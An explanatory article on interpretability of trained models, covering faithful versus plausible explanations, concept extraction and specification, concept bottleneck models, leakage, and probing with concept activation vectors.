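# Human-readable explanations of trained models: extracting concepts and specifying them in advance

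## Two ways to connect human words with a trained model

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Banks use these models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and the public knows them best as chatbots. A model works only with numbers, but the people who use it or are affected by its decisions usually want reasons in words. The field that tries to supply those reasons is called interpretability or explainable AI.

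### From input to output

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of simple units ("neurons") stacked in layers. Each unit, as Freiesleben (2023) explains in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. If *x* is the list of numbers that enters a layer, *W* the table of the layer's weights, *b* a list of constants and *f* the fixed function, the layer computes

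*a* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*),

and the list *a* is that layer's *activation*. The next layer takes *a* as its input, and so on until the last layer produces the output, which may be a probability that a borrower will default or a score for every word that could come next in a text. A language model first cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation for each token at each layer. In a large model each of these lists holds thousands of numbers.

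A list of *n* numbers marks a point in a space of *n* dimensions, and a *direction* is a vector in that space. To measure how far an activation points along a direction, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. For example, the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, while the activation (−1, 1) with the same direction gives 0.2. If the value is high for striped images and low for plain ones, the network may encode "striped" along that direction. Researchers look at directions because single units are often hard to interpret. One unit may respond to several kinds of thing, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

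The weights come from training. A procedure called gradient descent compares the model's outputs with the right answers for a batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. Developers choose the data, the arrangement of the layers and the measure of error, but they do not choose what any particular weight is for. Training does not record this either. It leaves only the final weights, each the result of many small corrections, so nobody can look up the reason for an output. Sharkey and colleagues write that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

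### A loan refusal

A *concept* is a property that some inputs have and others do not, such as "striped" or "the user is a doctor". People also use concepts, as when a child who has learned addition solves a sum she has never seen before. Freiesleben therefore sets two conditions for claiming that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active when the model receives instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must change the concept's role in the prediction.

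An *explanation* is any account of why a model produced an output, or of how the model works in general. It can be highlighted words, a set of rules or a paragraph of prose. A *rationale* is narrower: a reason for an output, stated in words by a person or a machine. Researchers judge both by two standards. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it correctly reports what caused the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, take these standards from earlier work and urge other researchers to keep them separate.

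An explanation can sound reasonable without describing how a model reached its decision. Suppose a lender trains a model on its own past loans, and the model rejects an applicant who earns £21,000 a year and asks for £15,000. The lender writes to the applicant that their income is too low for that sum. The income is low, and an experienced loan officer might well have refused for the same reason. Then someone reruns the application, changing one item at a time. The model still rejects it with the income raised to £60,000, but approves it with the original income and a postcode from the other side of the river, which shows that the model had decided by postcode. Changing an input or an internal value and observing how the output changes is called an *intervention*.

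The rationale in the letter is plausible and describes the applicant accurately, but it doesn't describe how the model made its decision. An applicant who believes the letter will wait for a pay rise, apply again and be refused again. A regulator who checks the letters for discrimination by district will find none.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a paper on explanations for tasks that combine images and text, points out that, by definition, a reason can be correct in its own right and still unfaithful, because the model may have reached the same conclusion by another path. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a setting. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations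 with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that people who ask for an explanation want to understand how the decision came about, not to be persuaded that it was right.

A careful reader cannot tell from the lender's letter alone whether it describes the model faithfully. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation by eye would not have needed the explanation, so faithfulness has to be tested separately. Such tests are urgently needed for language models because, according to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), their explanations of themselves favour plausibility over accuracy. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and will therefore differ from what the model does for some inputs. "It goes by postcode" might be true for nearly all of the lender's applicants but false for the few with a bankruptcy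 on record.

### Specifying and extracting

Someone who wants to put the true reason for the refusal into words can start from the words or from the model. *Specifying* a concept means naming it in advance and supplying a definition, rules, labels or examples. *Extracting* a concept means finding a variable that the model already uses and then describing it in words. The timing is a separate choice. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, distinguishes concepts introduced while building a model from concepts obtained after training. In both cases, people can name the concepts beforehand or let a procedure discover them.

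To specify concepts in advance in the loan case, the lender's staff would first list what ought to matter: income, existing debt and steady employment. They would then have to decide what counts as steady and label a few thousand old applications. With those labels, they could build a new model that first estimates the named concepts and then decides from those alone, or they could search the existing model's activations for directions that match the concepts. Because the staff chose the concepts at the outset, no one would need to name them afterward. If a model decides through named concepts, a person can also correct a wrong concept by hand and so repair the prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) records this advantage for designs with human labels.

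Labelling is the most laborious part, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that turning even one concept into a data set can take substantial human effort. The search can also find only concepts that somebody already had in mind, so it would miss "postcode" at the lender, where nobody had written it down.

A worse danger is forcing human terms on a model that does not use them. Income and postcode are correlated in the lender's records because richer people live in richer districts. A small classifier trained to read "low income" from the activations could succeed by detecting the district, or an income figure that the later layers ignore. Its success would look like proof that the model uses income, though it meets only the first of Freiesleben's two conditions. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey of such methods, describes the general problem that the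 classifier may have found a mere correlation between activation and concept.

There is little reason to assume that a model uses the same concepts as people. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) did it with a Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some that no human uses.

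Extracting avoids this difficulty at the start, because it takes the model as it is. It needs access to the activations and a large, varied set of inputs. The procedure that Poché and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. Cut the model in two at a chosen layer, run the inputs through the first part and record the activations.
2. Train a second, simpler model to find recurring patterns in those activations.
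3. Give each pattern a label, for instance by looking at the inputs that activate it most.
4. Estimate how much each pattern contributes to the output.

The steps might reveal a pattern in the loan model that is strong for applicants from eleven districts and makes refusal much more likely, even if nobody suspected it beforehand.

But the pattern has no name, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* notes that users have to name the concepts a model learns without labels. An analyst sees that most of the eleven districts are poor and writes "deprived area". The districts may instead share a branch office that lent recklessly for a few years, leaving many unpaid loans in the data. In that case the name is wrong even though the pattern is real, and anyone who relies on the name will mispredict what the model does with a poor district that never had such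 a branch. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers have commonly treated a first description as a conclusion in published work when it was only a hypothesis, and that several convincing interpretations later turned out to be false.

### What expert systems could explain

Specifying is the older of the two routes. In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI researchers built *expert systems*, programs made of if–then rules that they wrote with the help of a specialist. One of the best known was MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections. It could explain its advice by printing the rules it was using, which a neural network cannot do.

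*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. MYCIN's rules used a library of 60 building blocks with English templates, so the program could turn any rule into a readable sentence. During a consultation, it kept a tree of its goals and recorded which rules it had tried for each goal and why any had failed. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program replied that it was trying to determine the category of the organism, listed the facts it had already established (gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to live with or without oxygen) and printed the rule that needed the missing fact. Typing HOW and the number of one of those facts showed the rule or user's answer that had established it. These explanations were faithful in the sense that the program had run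 the rules it displayed.

*Knowledge Engineering*, the MYCIN team's chapter on getting rules from experts, describes the process as a bottleneck and identifies the first step, helping a specialist conceptualise and structure what he or she knows, as the hardest. A slow cycle followed, in which the expert proposed a rule, an engineer coded it and reran old cases, the two discussed whatever had gone wrong, and the expert tried new cases until the next problem appeared. Experience undercut the team's assumptions that experts could write each rule without looking at the others and without learning how the program combined them.

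William Clancey found a different weakness when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the edited reprint of a 1983 article, he examines several of these rules, including "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The medical reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, but this reason was not in the rule or anywhere else in the program. MYCIN could explain the rule only by printing it and showing which goal it served.

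When the researchers asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that Clancey judged they were plainly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. The program tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which someone had entered them, so the order of entry was often the only reason it asked one question before another.

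A user who asks "why" may want the cause of an output or a justification for it. MYCIN could supply the cause, but its rules left out the justification. The lender's letter offers a respectable justification but gets the cause wrong. Even when a program follows its specified knowledge exactly, its explanation may not satisfy the person asking.

Adding the missing justifications is hard because they have no natural end. Justifying the tetracycline rule leads to how the drug binds in bone, and from there to chemical bonding theory. Clancey concluded that where an explanation stops has to depend on its purpose and on what the listener already knows. A decade later Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, gave up the idea that a rule has one objective justification. People can rationalise a rule in any number of ways as circumstances change, and it is more useful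 to record which shortcomings in the earlier version led to the new one.

### Three questions before choosing a method

Clancey's point about the listener applies equally to trained models, so it is natural to begin with who needs the explanation. An applicant knows what a postcode is, but a numbered direction in the ninth layer means something only to an engineer with access to the model. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) compares highlighted passages, free-text reasons and step-by-step reasoning, and argues that no single form suits every task and user.

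It also matters *whether the explanation concerns one output or the whole model*. Rerunning one application with a new postcode shows what tipped that case, but a regulator cannot learn from it how many of last year's refusals depended on postcode. A statement that is true of the model in general may also be false of the applicant with the bankruptcy. Poché and colleagues sketch a debugging session that depends on this difference. A practitioner examines a model that labels the emotion in a sentence. The words that the software highlights in individual sentences look sensible, yet several predictions are wrong. Looking at the concepts behind each emotion across the whole data set suggests that the model separates "fear" and "sadness" badly, and further checks trace the errors to data sources that numbered the emotions differently.

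It also matters *what people will do with the explanation*. A false explanation is good enough for some purposes. Clancey reports that medical students long learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Research has discredited the explanation, but it still works as a memory aid. An explanation also doesn't have to be faithful to help people decide when to trust an output, which Sun counts under *utility*. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions but learn nothing true about how the model works. That kind of help is no use to an applicant who contests a refusal or an engineer who must stop the model from deciding by postcode. They need to know which variable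 produced the decision, and they need evidence that changing it changes the result.

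## Building a model that decides through named concepts

An engineer can supply that evidence by building the model so that only named concepts reach the final decision. This design, called a *concept bottleneck model*, has two stages. The first stage, *g*, turns an input *x* into one score for each concept. The second stage, *h*, receives only those scores, not the original X-ray or loan application, and turns them into an answer, so the output is *h*(*g*(*x*)). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design, although similar systems for recognising faces and animals existed by 2009.

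The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the concepts. A radiologist might list bone spurs and a narrow joint space, or a language model might propose concepts from the names of the classes.
2. Score every training example on every concept. People can do this by hand, or a *vision-language model* can do it. That kind of model turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers and gives a picture and a fitting phrase similar lists. The similarity between a photograph and the phrase "striped coat" becomes the photograph's score.
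3. Train the first stage to predict the concept scores from the input.
4. Train the second stage to predict the answer from the concept scores.
5. For a new input, read the scores, replace any that are wrong, run the second stage again and see whether the answer changes.

The last step is a *concept intervention*. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she sets the bone spur score to zero and the model grades the knee again. The same operation yields explanations such as "without the narrow joint space, the model would have given a lower grade". These explanations describe the model's behavior and don't establish what causes arthritis. As Koh and colleagues point out, swelling might predict the severity of arthritis without causing it, and a model could still use a swelling score to improve its predictions.

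### Independent, sequential and joint training

*Independent* training fits both stages to the human labels, so *h* learns from true concept values. In use, however, *h* receives the imperfect predictions of *g*, which it never met in training. *Sequential* training fits *g* first and then fits *h* to the predictions of *g*, which lets *h* adapt to the first stage's typical errors. *Joint* training fits both stages at once by minimising

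task error + λ × concept error,

where the developer picks λ. A very large λ approaches sequential training. As λ shrinks towards zero, the concepts stop mattering and the result is an ordinary network.

Koh and colleagues compared the three on two tasks. In one, the models used ten clinical concepts to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in about 36,000 knee X-rays. In the other, they used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs.

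| Training | Typical error in knee grade (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. This task is a favourable case because radiologists assign the grade from the same clinical signs the model uses as concepts, so the list of concepts is nearly complete. On the bird task, every bottleneck model lost some accuracy, though the joint model lost the least.

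The researchers then simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting just two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results once all ten were correct, as expected, since its second stage had learned from true values. The error of a joint model with a very small λ rose slightly when it received the true concepts, because its scores no longer closely matched the concepts they were named after.

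The bird results are harder to interpret. The attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as black-winged. A "corrected" attribute therefore describes the species and reveals part of the answer. The researchers replaced only attributes visible in the photograph, but still called the results optimistic. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in preparing a user study on these photographs. Some had labels for body parts hidden by a wing or a branch, and the experimenters had to exclude those photographs.

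### When the names do no work

Hand labels are expensive, so many later systems start from a finished image model and let a vision-language model supply the concept scores. The image model turns a picture *x* into an *embedding* *f*(*x*), which is its activation just before the output. A table of weights *W*<sub>c</sub> turns the embedding into concept scores, and a second table *W*<sub>f</sub> turns the scores into class scores. The whole computation is

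*W*<sub>f</sub> *W*<sub>c</sub> *f*(*x*).

Two linear maps in a row are equivalent to one. If *W* = *W*<sub>f</sub>*W*<sub>c</sub>, the model computes *W f*(*x*), which is what an ordinary classifier without concepts would compute.

A small case shows what this does to the names. Let the embedding have two numbers, and suppose the best classifier takes the first as the score for "zebra" and the second as the score for "horse". A photograph with embedding (3, 1) is then a zebra. Now insert two concepts from Roman law. Let "usufruct" be the sum of the two numbers and "praetor" the first minus the second:

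usufruct = 3 + 1 = 4, praetor = 3 − 1 = 2.

The second stage needs only to take half the sum and half the difference of these scores:

zebra = ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3, horse = ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1.

It has recovered the embedding exactly, and will do so for every photograph. The printed explanation would read "zebra, because usufruct is 4 and praetor is 2". An intervention would even seem to confirm this explanation, since changing "praetor" from 2 to −2 gives zebra 1 and horse 3, which changes the prediction from zebra to horse. The scores do cause the output, but their names don't describe anything in the picture.

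The same trick works whenever *W*<sub>c</sub> loses no information, because *W*<sub>f</sub> can then include its inverse. Training the stages one after the other does not prevent it, because the second stage adapts to the first stage's output. The number of concepts is what matters. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) cites earlier findings that even random concepts preserve accuracy once their number approaches the length of the embedding. To prevent this, the paper uses a decision tree with a small set of concepts at each branch, so that classifying a photograph of a cat no longer involves scores for "doors" and "body paint".

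In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) named this the *linearity problem* and measured it. They tested linear bottleneck models whose concepts were either random strings of letters or vocabulary from a Wikipedia article on Roman law. Both kinds sorted pictures into the 100 classes of ImageNet100 with over 85% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for a classifier working directly on the embedding. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model's concepts are relevant to the pictures.

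Their repair is a first stage with two linear layers and a ReLU between them, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second stage can then no longer undo the whole first stage. With relevant concepts, this design reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet100. Irrelevant concepts lowered that by about 25 percentage points, to roughly 60%, where guessing would give 1%. Accuracy probably stays this high because the last layer of the first stage is still linear and still merges with *W*<sub>f</sub>. The classifier can therefore use everything that passes through the ReLU, and the named concepts still don't account for its decisions.

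Tapli and colleagues also propose a test of the concept list that needs no training. For each picture, take the 100 concepts that the vision-language model scores highest, convert their scores into shares *p*<sub>j</sub> that add up to 1, and compute the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>j</sub> log *p*<sub>j</sub>.

*H* is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of about 4.61 when all 100 fit equally well or badly. On ImageNet100, relevant concepts averaged 3.66, Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. The relevant list's average is equivalent to spreading the weight evenly over about 39 concepts, and the Roman law list's to spreading it over about 90. The test separates the lists poorly on the bird photographs, where the attributes that people had chosen scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49. The values also depend on the vision-language model, so no single threshold applies to all models.

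### How a score carries more than its name

A bottleneck can fail even when each concept is relevant and the first stage predicts it well. Suppose the lender of the postcode case builds a bottleneck model from its old records with joint training. Two applicants both have low incomes, so the correct label for "low income" is 1 for each. The first stage gives 0.62 to the applicant from a district that the lender used to refuse and 0.58 to the applicant from across the river. Rounded to yes or no, both scores are right. The second stage computes

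100 × (score − 0.60),

which is +2 for the first applicant and −2 for the second. The usual logistic function turns these into refusal probabilities of 88% and 12%. The postcode has decided again, this time through a score labelled "low income", and the letter to the first applicant is as misleading as before.

This is called *leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines it using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A score leaks information about the task if it reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. The two applicants' scores reveal their likely outcomes, which the true concept can't do because it is the same for both. A score can also leak information about another concept.

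Joint training encourages such gaps, because pulling the two scores apart lowers the task error and barely affects the concept error. Sequential training does not adjust the first stage to the task, but the second stage can still learn to use any gap that exists. Independent training is safer because the second stage is trained only on zeros and ones, so it cannot learn to use the difference between 0.62 and 0.58.

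Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a loan officer checks the second applicant's payslips and sets "low income" to its true value of 1, the formula gives 100 × 0.40 = 40, a near-certain refusal. The correction therefore reverses a decision that may well have been right.

### Should a builder remove leakage?

Most researchers in the field treat leakage as a defect. They argue that it makes corrections unpredictable, hides the use of shortcuts such as the postcode, and prevents anyone from reconstructing a decision, because the scores carry more information than their names indicate. One response is to pass only yes-or-no values to the second stage, but this lowers accuracy considerably. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the scores with language. A fixed model writes several captions for each picture, a program deletes class names and group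 names from them, and a text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. The researchers call this free of leakage by construction. Training cannot reshape the captions, so it cannot encode extra information in them as it can in decimal scores. However, a caption may still mention a background that hints at the class, and the text classifier is itself a neural network whose decisions need explaining.

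Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage would make these models useless in practice, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If nobody labelled "scales", a strict bottleneck has no good way to recognise reptiles, however well it scores fur and stripes. The missing information still has to reach the answer, so the sensible course is to control how it does.

He proposes that leakage is *benign* when it meets two conditions. The scores must carry any information the answer needs that the named concepts lack (*sufficiency*), and the information about each named concept must sit in the part that an intervention replaces (*localisation*). To encourage both, he adds the task error after someone has set every named concept to its true value as a term in the training loss.

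For his main test he kept only 22 bird attributes and also gave the model 500 unnamed numbers. With the new training term, it identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for a strict, independently trained model with the same 22 attributes. It predicted the attributes about as well as the strict model, and it identified birds more accurately when he corrected those predictions. He also compared the five most heavily weighted inputs to the second stage for each species. The model trained with the new term shared 4.3 of the five with the strict model on average, nearly as many as two training runs of the strict model shared with each other (4.5). Without the new term, the overlap with the strict model fell to 2.0.

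These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins interventions, but they give weaker support to the claim that the explanation remains adequate. Five named concepts can have the largest individual weights even when 500 unnamed numbers together outweigh them, and the 26 points of extra accuracy must come from information outside the 22 attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with the same list could explain no more while misidentifying far more birds. That trade-off suits a birdwatcher, but the refused applicant is in a different position because the unexplained part of the decision may be the postcode. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that hidden shortcuts are a legitimate concern, which he attributes to neural networks in general, and offers no rebuttal.

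The defence also relies on what happens once every concept has been corrected, but few users will correct them all. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, examined what happens when only some are corrected. They first proved that the two conditions do not guarantee safe corrections. Even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, replacing a predicted concept with its true value can raise the error by any amount. The second stage may have learned to compensate for the first stage's mistakes, and it still compensates after a mistake is corrected.

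They then trained models on 80 different lists of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes one by one in 512 random orders. Models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's term performed better once all 50 attributes were correct, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no correction. Such points were more common when the list left out more attributes. The team's remedy samples pairs of states during training, the second with one more correct concept than the first, and penalises any increase in error from the first to the second. It reduced the share of orders with such a point to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%.

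The size of the harm matters as much as its frequency. Verghese and colleagues count any rise in the average task error as harm, even if the model's predicted species stays the same for every bird. The worst rise along a path averaged 0.0054 before the remedy and 0.0004 after it. A user who corrects a few concepts is therefore unlikely to make the model much worse, but can't assume that each true correction helps.

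### Building the bottleneck from extracted concepts

A builder can address the problem of incomplete lists by taking the concepts from a model that already performs the task. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, combining extraction with specification. Lists written in advance had worked badly for them. For photographs of skin lesions, for example, a language model had proposed concepts such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report", which no photograph of a lesion can show.

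Their pipeline starts from a trained image classifier and extracts candidate concepts from its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits each activation into a few features from a large learned set. For each feature, GPT-4.1 receives ten images that activate it strongly and ten that do not, and proposes a name. Because the name may be wrong, the researchers do not use the features themselves as the bottleneck. Instead, they have GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 images for whether the named concept is present, and train a new concept stage on those labels so that its scores reflect the named concept even if the original feature responded to something else. They then fit a linear second stage on these scores.

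The second stage has to rely on few concepts per prediction. De Santis and colleagues multiply each concept's score by its weight to get its contribution to a class, and count how many concepts it takes to cover 95% of the total contribution. In the strictest setting this number averages five. It is an average and not a cap, and the remaining 5% may be spread over many more. At that setting the accuracies were:

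| Images | Original classifier | Extracted concepts | Best rival bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The extracted concepts therefore recover much of the accuracy lost with lists written in advance, though the seven-point loss on skin lesions is substantial. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or about $420 for the 2,648 concepts on ImageNet. The explanations are short enough to check. For example, the model misdiagnosed one lesion as a basal cell carcinoma after giving a high score to "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero produced the correct diagnosis.

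Restricting the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. When the researchers replaced the concept names with random words on the bird task, the real concepts performed clearly better at three to five concepts per prediction, but this advantage largely disappeared from about ten upwards. Even at three to five, random words performed far better than chance. De Santis and colleagues also acknowledge a limit that applies to every model in this section. The second stage is readable, but the first is an ordinary neural network, and there is no systematic way to check that it detects "blue-gray nests" by looking at the nests.

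### Bottlenecks in language models

Researchers first applied the design to text in classifiers. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on recognising hate speech, describes two of these. In Text Bottleneck Models, GPT-4 infers the concepts without human labels, while CB-LLM gets its concepts from ChatGPT. Typical concepts are "personal threats" and "irony or sarcasm". *Concept Layers* (2025) proposes inserting the named scores at any layer of an existing language model. According to *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), many of these methods need an explicit list of concepts or place a single concept stage near the output.

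Generating text through named concepts is harder than classifying it, because no list of concepts contains everything that determines the next word. Models usually carry the remaining information on a second path. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that CB-LLM runs an unnamed path beside the concepts and uses adversarial training to remove concept information from it. One part of the system is trained to detect the concepts in that path, while another is trained to prevent their detection.

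Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built the idea into a model from the start of its training. Their Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts. An automatic pipeline extracted the concepts from millions of documents and labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. Just before the output, the model splits its activation *a* into three parts:

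*a* = *k* + *u* + *ε*.

Here *k* is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, *u* is a similar sum for a much larger set of unnamed ones, and *ε* is the remainder. The last step is linear, so the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. If a named concept has a score of 0.8 and its vector adds 2.5 to a token's score at full strength, the concept contributes 2.0. To steer the model, a user adds or subtracts a concept's vector. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

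This is not strictly a bottleneck. The remainder *ε* is whatever *k* and *u* leave over, so the three parts always add up to the original activation and no information has to pass through a named concept. Madsen and colleagues use training to encourage the model to base its predictions on the concepts, for example by randomly switching off the remainder. They measure success by the share of a prediction that runs through the concepts, but they count unnamed concepts too, so the share could be high even if few people could read the explanation.

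Madsen and colleagues distinguish *causal* faithfulness, where a variable has the stated effect on the output, from *semantic* faithfulness, where its description covers what it encodes. Exact sums don't prove semantic faithfulness, because if a variable named "sports" also carries information about gender, the sum is still correct but the name is incomplete. In a blind study, people rated how well names fitted the words typical of a concept, and gave the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by people 3.50. The pipeline produced the automatic names before the model existed, so the ratings don't measure how well those names describe what the model's variables came to encode.

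### Checks for the builder

To test whether the concept names matter, researchers can replace the list with the same number of random words, repeat the labelling and training, and compare the accuracies. If they are close, the names do not explain the model's decisions. Each concept also needs labels on images from all classes. One earlier system that De Santis and colleagues tested looked for each concept only in images of the class it was supposed to describe. Learning the concept was then nearly the same as learning the class, and random words matched the original classifier's accuracy with one or two concepts per prediction.

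Researchers should also *intervene on the concepts* one at a time, in several orders, and all at once. They should count the right answers that become wrong as well as the wrong ones that become right, and use only corrections that a person could make from the input. Rounding all the scores to 0 or 1 and rerunning the second stage also helps. The lender's two applicants would then receive the same decision, which would show that their earlier decisions differed because of the decimals. The swap is still necessary when an intervention succeeds, since changing "praetor" changed the model's answer from zebra to horse.

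The builder should *compare the model with an unrestricted one* that uses the same data and the same embedding. A large gap in performance means the list of concepts lacks something the task needs, as with the 22 bird attributes. A gap near zero is reassuring only if the list is plausibly complete, as it was for the knees. If a model with a short, patchy list performs as well as the unrestricted one, the builder should look for leakage before showing anyone the explanations.

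## Looking for a named concept inside a finished model

Most models in use have no bottleneck, and their owners rarely want to rebuild them. The lender of the postcode case might ask instead whether the model it already runs contains anything that corresponds to "low income". The usual tool for this is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a named concept from a model's activations. Fitting one leaves the model itself unchanged:

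1. Collect examples of the concept and counterexamples. For "striped", these might be 50 photographs of striped things and 50 random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the activation *a* at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier, which learns weights *v* and a constant *b* so that *v* · *a* + *b* is positive for the striped photographs and negative for the others.
4. Check the classifier on photographs it has not met before.
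5. Take *v* as the direction of "striped".

The points where *v* · *a* + *b* equals zero form a flat boundary between the two groups, and *v* is the normal, or the vector at right angles to that boundary. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues named this vector the *concept activation vector* in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). In one of their tests, 30 photographs per concept from a search engine were enough to find the vector.

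The counterexamples matter as much as the examples. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, fitted probes for clinical concepts in a skin cancer model. The probes were right only 50–65% of the time when the counterexamples were random images, and 60–75% of the time when they were images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking examples and counterexamples from the same class, since otherwise the concept vector may point partly towards the class.

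The classifier's normal can also be the wrong vector to use. Suppose the first number in an activation is stripes plus brightness and the second is brightness. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its normal is (1, −1). But adding stripes to a picture changes the activation along (1, 0), and moving along (1, −1) would also darken the picture. *SwordBench* (2026) describes the general problem as weights that filter a signal rather than represent it. One remedy, used in *ConEx* (2026), is to subtract the average activation of the counterexamples from that of the examples. This gives (1, 0) if both sets are equally bright on average.

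### Stripes and zebras

A direction alone reveals nothing about the output. Kim and colleagues connected the two with *testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV). Let *h*(*a*) be the model's score for "zebra", computed from the activation *a*. Its gradient ∇*h*(*a*) lists how fast the score rises as each number in *a* increases. The sensitivity of one photograph to stripes is

*S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*,

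and the TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive.

Take ten zebra photographs and let *v* be (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for the first photograph is (2, −0.5), then *S* = 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Suppose the ten sensitivities are

0.8, 0.5, 1.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.02, 0.7, −0.1.

Eight of them are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8.

Any two sets of photographs yield a direction and a score, so that number has to be compared with others. Kim and colleagues refit the concept's vector many times, typically 500, with fresh random counterexamples each time, and keep the concept only if a *t*-test shows that the scores differ from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues compare the scores with those of random directions, made by replacing the striped photographs with random ones. For example, five runs for "striped" might give 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, while five random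 directions give 0.3, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7. One random direction beats the striped average, so a single run would prove nothing. But the random scores scatter around 0.5, while the striped ones stay near 0.8. Kim and colleagues used this kind of test to reject "dotted", which had scored high for zebras in one layer.

The researchers also tested TCAV on a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions, which showed how much each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. When fifty people were given heat maps of important pixels instead of TCAV scores, they correctly judged whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

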